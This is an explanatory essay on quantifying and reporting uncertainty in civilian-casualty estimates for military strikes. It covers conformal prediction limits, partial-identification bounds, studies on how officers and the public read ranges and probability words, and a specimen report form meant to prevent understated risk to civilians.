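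Take 19 past strikes. For each one, subtract the forecast from the number killed, so that a positive error means the forecast was too low. Sort the errors from lowest to highest, and suppose that the last four are 3, 4, 7 and 25. To get a limit that 90 per cent of outcomes should stay below, work out which error to use:

position = 90 per cent × (number of past cases + 1) = 0.9 × 20 = 18

The 18th error is 7. If the forecast for the next strike is 5 deaths, the upper limit is 12.

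If the new strike is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places in the sorted list once it is included. It therefore has a 10 per cent chance of landing in the top two places, above the 7. This holds however bad the estimator is, because a bad estimator has large past errors and so gets a high limit.

In the example of 100 strikes forecast at 3 deaths each, the 90 per cent limit is 30 deaths and the 89 per cent limit is zero. Limits at higher percentages need more past cases, and a 99 per cent limit needs at least 99.

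The guarantee applies to all strikes taken together. If four fifths of strikes hit isolated vehicles and always stay within the limit, the other fifth, on homes, could exceed it half the time and 90 per cent of all strikes would still be within it. Analysts can calculate a separate limit for homes if they have enough past strikes on homes.

### When the next strikes are unlike the last

The standard method assumes that new strikes resemble past ones, and war breaks that assumption. Suppose that 90 of 100 past strikes were in ordinary districts, where the forecast was never more than 2 deaths too low. The other ten were in crowded districts, where the forecasts were too low by 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 15, 18, 22, 30 and 41 deaths. The method takes the 91st smallest error, which is 6, and adds it to each new forecast to get an upper limit meant to cover 90 per cent of strikes. If people then flee and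 half of all new strikes are in crowded districts, the limit still holds in the ordinary districts but in only about one in ten of the crowded cases. It then covers 55 per cent of strikes, and the calculation does not reveal the drop.

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published a repair in 2019. Each past case gets a weight:

weight = share of such cases now ÷ share of such cases in the past

Crowded districts have gone from 10 to 50 per cent of strikes, so the analyst gives each crowded case a weight of 5 and each ordinary case a weight of 0.56. The analyst then finds the error below which 90 per cent of the total weight lies, with a small allowance for the new case. That error is 30, so the analyst adds 30 instead of 6 to the forecast, and the limit again holds for at least 90 per cent of strikes.

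Because the reweighted result depends so heavily on ten strikes, the 100 weighted cases carry only about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also works only for covariate shift, when a crowded district still produces the same errors as before. If half the phones have since gone dead, forecasts in crowded districts will be too low by a wider margin than before, and reweighting old errors will not reveal this.

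Weighting also requires analysts to know which districts are crowded now, which the Gaza method could not detect. Nor can it make up for cases missing from the record: if no past strike hit a school full of displaced families, there is no error to weight. Similarly, when a cut-off affects which strikes are approved, weighting can correct for strikes that were less likely to be approved, but not for a class of strikes that nobody ever approved.

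Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version in 2021 that does not need to know what has changed. It adjusts after every outcome:

next miss rate = current miss rate + step × (target miss rate − miss)

A "miss" is 1 if the deaths exceeded the limit and 0 if they did not. The miss rate is the share of outcomes that the method allows above the next limit. With a target of 10 per cent and a step of 0.05, a single miss lowers the rate from 10 to 5.5 per cent, which raises the next limit. Each outcome within the limit raises the rate by half a percentage point. Three misses in a row take the rate from 10 per cent to below zero, and the method then gives no finite limit. A commander could reasonably stop using the estimator at that point.

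Over a long run, the share of strikes in which deaths exceed the limit approaches the 10 per cent target, whatever happens to the population. With these settings, Gibbs and Candès's formula keeps that share within 2 percentage points of the target over 1,000 strikes. Over 100 strikes, the gap could be up to 19 points, so deaths could exceed the limit in nearly three strikes in ten.

Adaptive correction needs a prompt and accurate death count after every strike, which military records often fail to provide. The official count for El Burr changed after seven years. Worse, if software treats a strike that nobody has assessed as one that killed nobody, every missing report counts as a success. Twenty such strikes in a row would raise the allowed miss rate from 10 to 20 per cent. With the 19 errors from before, the margin added to the forecast would fall from 7 deaths to 3, so the missing assessments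 would make the forecast look more certain.

The method also cannot show how well estimates work for crowded buildings until someone has bombed one. Checking estimates against headcounts in buildings that planners considered striking but did not would give results sooner, and no one would die if an estimate was wrong.

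## Reporting uncertainty to the people who approve strikes

Testing an estimator does little good if the officer who approves a strike sees only a single number. In the invented sector of 200 buildings, phone counts give an estimate of 2.5 people per building, but the 500 people who remain have gathered in 25 buildings, 20 in each. Suppose a bomb kills everyone in the building it hits, and a strike needs a senior officer's approval only if planners expect it to kill more than 5 civilians. Because the estimate is 2.5, a strike on any of the 200 buildings could go ahead without that approval, though one strike in eight would kill 20 people.

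The officer needs at least two more figures. One is the chance that the building holds more people than the cut-off allows:

chance of exceeding the cut-off = buildings above the cut-off that fit what planners know ÷ all buildings that fit what planners know

The other is the worst plausible case, defined here as the number the true figure should exceed at most one time in twenty.

| What planners know | Average | Chance of more than 5 people | Worst plausible case |
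|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sector | 2.5 | 12.5% | 20 |
| The target is home half the time | 11.25 | 56% | 20 |
| Someone is home now | 20 | 100% | 20 |

In the first row, all 200 buildings fit, and 25 of them are above the cut-off. In the last row, only the 25 occupied buildings fit, so the chance is 25 ÷ 25. The middle row is halfway between the two.

The average is still useful for a whole campaign. Forty strikes on buildings picked only by sector would kill 100 people on average, all of them in about five of the strikes. But the average doesn't show how concentrated the deaths are, and the chance of exceeding the cut-off doesn't show whether a crowded building holds 6 people or 100. A one-in-twenty limit also misses rarer disasters, so an analyst who suspects one should report it separately.

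### Reporting only what the data support

A real analyst would not know that 25 buildings hold 20 people each. The economist Charles Manski has spent decades studying what to report when important data are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) recommends starting with the range that the data support without any assumption about the missing part. The analyst then adds assumptions one at a time and shows how much each narrows the range. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion more exact but less believable.

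Suppose observers have managed to count the people in 60 of the 200 buildings. They found 54 empty and 6 with 20 people each, and nobody knows anything about the other 140. Manski's formula for missing data gives the limits:

lowest share above the cut-off = counted buildings above it ÷ all buildings = 6 ÷ 200 = 3 per cent

highest share above the cut-off = (counted buildings above it + uncounted buildings) ÷ all buildings = 146 ÷ 200 = 73 per cent

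The gap of 70 percentage points equals the share of buildings that nobody counted. An analyst could replace it with a single figure of 10 per cent by assuming that the uncounted buildings resemble the counted ones, which statisticians often do and call "missing at random". Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is especially doubtful in a war, when observers count the buildings they can see into and families hide in the others.

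Usually planners have no counts and must rely on phones. In the same sector, 250 of the 1,000 prewar phones are still active, towers elsewhere have detected 300, and 450 are silent. Suppose no building has room for more than 100 people. The first four rows below add one assumption at a time. The last two are alternatives that each build on the fourth.

| Assumption | Average per building | Chance of more than 5 people | Most people in one building |
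|---|---|---|---|
| None about where people went | 0 to 100 | 0–100% | 100 |
| Nobody has moved in, each phone stands for two residents, and phones detected elsewhere belong to people who left | 2.5 to 7 | 0–100% | 100 |
| The owners of silent phones have left too | 2.5 | 0–42% | 100 |
| No building holds more than twice its prewar residents | 2.5 | 0–42% | 20 |
| Either: households stayed or left whole, and took nobody in | 2.5 | 25% | 10 |
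| Or: every building emptied equally | 2.5 | 0% | 3 |

The 42 per cent in the third row is the largest share of the 200 buildings that could be above the cut-off if they held 500 people in total. In groups of six, those people would occupy 83 buildings, or about 42 per cent. An average of 2.5 people per building is therefore compatible with any chance from zero to 42 per cent that a given building is above the cut-off.

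The second row narrows the average a good deal but does not narrow the chance of exceeding the cut-off at all. The third row is the assumption built into the Gaza phone formula. If the network is unreliable, an analyst cannot defend that assumption and has to stop at the second row. The Mosul house, which held at least seven times as many people as its owner's family, casts doubt on the otherwise plausible fourth row.

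The last two rows give exact but contradictory answers, and the phone data fit both equally well. If planners know that someone is home, the first puts ten people in the building and the second puts two or three. Manski calls such pairs "dueling certitudes". Both are wrong in the invented sector, where the true chance is 12.5 per cent.

More data can narrow the range without making it less believable. If the analyst trusts the phone total of 500 and also has the 60 counts, the six crowded buildings account for 120 people. The other 380 people are enough to have six in each of at most 63 uncounted buildings, so the chance is between 3 and about 35 per cent. Analysts can also combine ranges from separate sources. If phone data support a total of 500 to 1,400 people and an aid agency's food lists support 900 to 2,000, and both are sound, the sector holds 900 to 1,400. If the two ranges did not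 overlap, at least one of the assumptions behind them would have to be false, and analysts could not see that from a single number from either source.

### How people read ranges and words

A correct range can still mislead its reader. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers who draw up shifts. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. Some versions also showed a shaded band around each forecast, with a wider band meaning more uncertainty.

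The staff were nearly perfect at spotting the days that needed a change to the plan, which the tool flagged for them, but did badly at identifying the days with the most or least uncertain forecasts. They scored 0.31 and 0.38 on those two questions, against 0.94 or more for the flagged days, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the right days they found with the share of their picks that were right. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 without the bands to 3.94 with them, on a seven-point scale, and was unrelated to how well they had answered.

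Confidence rose to 4.44 when people could also see how past forecasts had performed, but the difference could be chance. Seeing past performance helped them with only one of the two questions about uncertainty. The sample is small, and everyone saw this version last, after they had practised. Still, the results suggest that an officer may misread a range yet respond correctly to a line that compares it with the cut-off.

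Readers also seem to pay little attention to how wide a range is. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. The text contained a bare figure, a figure with a range, or a figure with a sentence warning that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the bare figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the first two was small enough to be chance. In a second experiment, the researchers doubled or halved the width of the range, and readers found the number about equally uncertain. The researchers suggest that people without context couldn't tell whether a range was wide or narrow. An officer who sees "2 to 7" for one house and "0 to 40" for another may need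 to be told what the difference means for the decision.

A label such as "low confidence" can make people less cautious when the risk is high. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, asked 923 members of the public to act as operators of an electrical circuit in an area at risk of wildfire and switch it off if the wind was too likely to pass 50 miles per hour. Participants won or lost small sums depending on the result. The best policy was to leave the circuit on when the chance was 25 per cent or less and switch it off at 50 per cent or more. In the first experiment, a "low confidence" note on the forecast made people more cautious at 25 per cent but less cautious at 50 and 75 per cent. If officers react the same way, a low-confidence note on a 75 per cent chance of exceeding a cut-off could make them more willing to strike.

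Words for probability have the opposite weakness to numbers, because people tend to think they understand them. US intelligence agencies share a scale for such words, with seven steps from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent). It appears in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the agencies. The directive grew out of the failed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University, a US government institution that teaches intelligence staff. In 2004 Congress required regular checks on whether analysts expressed uncertainty properly.

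Other professionals attach quite different numbers to the same words for likelihood. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 19 professional avalanche forecasters said how many times in 100 they took each word to mean.

| Word | US intelligence scale | Range among 19 avalanche forecasters | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| possible | not on the scale | 2–50 | 23 |
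| likely | 55–80 | 8–64 | 48 |
| very likely | 80–95 | 28–90 | 72 |

Other research gives different averages. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use "possible" for anything from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. A table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) draws on a 1967 study in which "likely" meant 72 per cent on average. Having software write the reports would not remove the problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that language models interpret such words differently from one another, and that a few match words to numbers no better than chance.

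The terms on the US scale describe how likely an event is but not how bad it would be, so they could mislead even a reader who knows the scale by heart. A 12.5 per cent chance counts as "very unlikely". An officer who reads that a strike is "very unlikely" to exceed the cut-off may not realise that, in the invented sector, this means 20 deaths in one strike out of eight.

Reporting uncertainty as a number is not enough if the people who choose the number are overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty countries, most of whom were attending courses for senior staff. The officials estimated the chance that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time. Officials who used words did no better,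 and 32 per cent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. The surveys measured quick intuition rather than careful analysis, and no question concerned the number of people in a building. But a planner with a few minutes to judge whether a house is empty also relies largely on intuition.

Analysts may not use the official scale much. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a "tiny percentage" used it. The analyst proposes four broader steps instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. Broader steps may suit political forecasts, but they would be worse for strikes. "Unlikely" would apparently cover everything below 30 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance of killing 20 people calls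 for a different decision from a 25 per cent chance.

### A specimen report

The invented entries below describe a house in an emptied sector where planners believe the target is at home. The force has tested its method on 40 occupied houses in similar sectors by asking residents afterwards how many people had been inside. The cut-off is 5, and the bomb would probably kill everyone in the house.

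| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number present | About 18 civilians |
| Range | 4 to 40 civilians. The true number was in this range for 36 of the 40 test houses. |
| Chance of exceeding the cut-off | High: 34 of the 40 test houses held more than 5 civilians. |
| Date of each input | List of residents: 2017. Phone count: today, 06:00. Image of the house: 9 days old. Last confirmation that the building is a home: 9 days ago. Sighting of the target: 3 hours ago. |
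| Assumptions | The sighting is correct. This house is like the 40 test houses. If the target is not there, the house may be empty. |
| Past performance | The phone formula gave 2 or 3 people for each test house and was too low for 38 of the 40. No test house was in a sector without phone service. |
| Check that would narrow the range | Call a resident or neighbour (20 minutes), or watch the doors for two nights. |
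| What would change the estimate | A phone outage, a new evacuation order, or reports of families arriving. |

Several of these lines follow ODNI's intelligence directive, which requires analysts to say how old their information is, separate information from assumptions, and name signs that would change the judgement. It also forbids putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The published US casualty worksheet has no space for most of this.

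The specimen gives counts as well as the word "high". In a skin cancer study that Rollwagen and colleagues cite, people relied on an AI system more appropriately when it expressed its uncertainty as frequencies. A count also shows how much evidence there is. With only 40 houses, the true share above the cut-off could plausibly be from about 70 to 93 per cent, and an officer can see that uncertainty more easily from "34 of 40" than from "85 per cent".

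The line on past performance is the hardest to fill in honestly, because few armed forces appear to have the data. If nobody has tested the method, the line should read "untested", and the range should come from stated assumptions, as in the table of bounds. A range learned from past errors, such as the one from past headcounts, applies only if the new house resembles the houses counted before, so the form has a separate place for that assumption.

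The specimen covers the people present but has only one short sentence about the weapon. A real report would also need lines on the share of people the weapon would kill or injure, with a separate range. With only one range, an officer could not tell whether visiting the house or using a smaller bomb would reduce the uncertainty more.

### When to report "no estimate"

The right entry for the number of people present is "no estimate" when the assumptions an analyst can defend allow any chance of exceeding the cut-off, from 0 to 100 per cent. Printing "0 to 100 people" would be accurate, but a reader in a hurry might take the midpoint as the estimate.

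Four situations should trigger it. A network failure may have caused the drop in detected phones, and nothing else shows where people are. The building may be of a kind nobody has tested, such as a school full of displaced families. The record of what the building is may have expired. Or two sources may give ranges that do not overlap, so at least one is wrong and nobody knows which.

A strike with no estimate must not be treated as if the estimate were zero, or escape the approval that a high estimate would require. Otherwise an analyst could get a doubtful strike through by declining to calculate. It is safer to treat the strike as above the cut-off for that approval until someone has made a check or a senior officer has accepted the risk in writing. Commanders whose troops are under fire may still have to act without an estimate, as in Mosul, where planners made none for the house. They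 could at least record that there was no estimate, and why, so that auditors could later count how often and where this happens.

### Objections

An officer with ten minutes will not study eight lines, and commanders are used to comparing one number with one limit, so they need a better number. An officer who reads only the third line of the specimen learns that 34 of 40 similar houses held more than 5 civilians. The phone formula alone would have given an estimate of 2 or 3 civilians.

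In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2020) weighs the reasons researchers might give for reporting single predictions and concludes that the practice has appeal only in certain limited contexts. One might be a strike whose whole range of estimated harm lies below the cut-off. Some evidence suggests that professionals can cope with ranges. In *Enabling stochastic programming for improved forest planning under uncertainty*, forestry analysts preferred an average with a minimum and maximum to a single figure, though some thought that financial markets might want something simpler. Commanders may also want something simpler than analysts do.

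Wide ranges would halt operations if officers had to reject every strike whose range reached above the cut-off, because that rule would stop strikes on empty buildings too. Manski describes two other rules for choosing when nobody can defend a probability. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall against its alternative is smallest.

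Suppose planners can attack the same target at a house, where between 0 and 10 civilians would die, or on a busy road, where 8 or 9 would die. A planner using maximin compares the worst cases and chooses the road, where at most 9 would die rather than 10. A planner using minimax regret compares how many more civilians each option could kill than the other. Attacking at the house could kill at most 2 more than attacking on the road (10 against 8), while attacking on the road could kill up to 9 more than attacking at the house (9 against 0). This planner therefore chooses the house, despite its wider range.

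The comparison works because both attacks bring the same military gain, so they differ only in deaths. It can't settle whether to attack at all, because that also depends on the military advantage. Reporting a wide range will delay some lawful strikes while someone checks, and some targets will escape. Reporting a single low number avoids the delay but shifts the risk to the people in the building.

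An analyst who wants a strike to go ahead could also adjust the range. In the invented sector, 175 of the 200 buildings are empty, so an upper limit that holds for 85 per cent of buildings is zero people, while one that holds for 90 per cent is 20. This seemingly technical choice decides whether the range crosses the cut-off. It probably affects readers as well. Fygenson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were more cautious when they saw a 95 per cent range than a 50 per cent range of the same forecast, perhaps because they looked only at whether the range crossed the limit.

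Analysts have even more freedom in choosing assumptions, since assuming that every building emptied equally reduces the chance of exceeding the cut-off to zero. Manski calls choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion "conflating science and advocacy". The best defence is for someone outside the strike team to fix the percentage and the permitted assumptions before anyone proposes a target. Analysts should also show what the range would be without their strongest assumption. For the sector, they would report "0 to 42 per cent" alongside "0 per cent". None of this helps if the force writes loose rules to begin with, and only tests against actual headcounts would expose that. But analysts can adjust a single number to get the result they want just as easily, and nobody would see which assumption they had changed.

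The worry about false legitimacy is harder to answer. A neat range may make a guess look scientific, and a commander or government may later cite it as a defence. The earlier range of 2.2 to 2.8 people in a house of ten, which reflected only chance error, shows how misleading such a range can be. The results from van der Bles and colleagues add to the worry because their readers trusted a number with a range almost as much as one without, and hardly reacted when the range doubled.

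For this reason, the form should not include a range that reflects only chance error. Written assumptions also let investigators ask why an analyst assumed that every building had emptied equally when nearly half the phones were silent. An estimate of 2.5 alone would leave them little to question. This protection is weak if the records stay secret and no one outside the force reads them.

Finally, approvers may ignore the uncertainty, as CNN's sources say commanders did with the age alerts before the Minab strike. Participants in Fygenson and colleagues' experiments did change their decisions in response to a confidence label, even though nobody had told them how to weigh it, but they had money at stake and were not making decisions in a war.

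Training helps a little. Friedman gave some officials two minutes of reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been, and their average Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.291 to 0.274. Someone who knew nothing and answered "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than even the trained officials did.

It is therefore safer to set a rule for what happens at a given figure than to rely on officers' judgement of it. A force could require that if the chance of exceeding the cut-off is above a stated level, such as 5 per cent, nobody may approve the strike until someone has made the check named on the form or a senior officer has written down why it was not feasible. In the invented sector, this rule would apply to all 200 buildings, including the 175 empty ones, because planners who know only the sector can't tell which are empty. They could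 often find out by phoning a neighbour.
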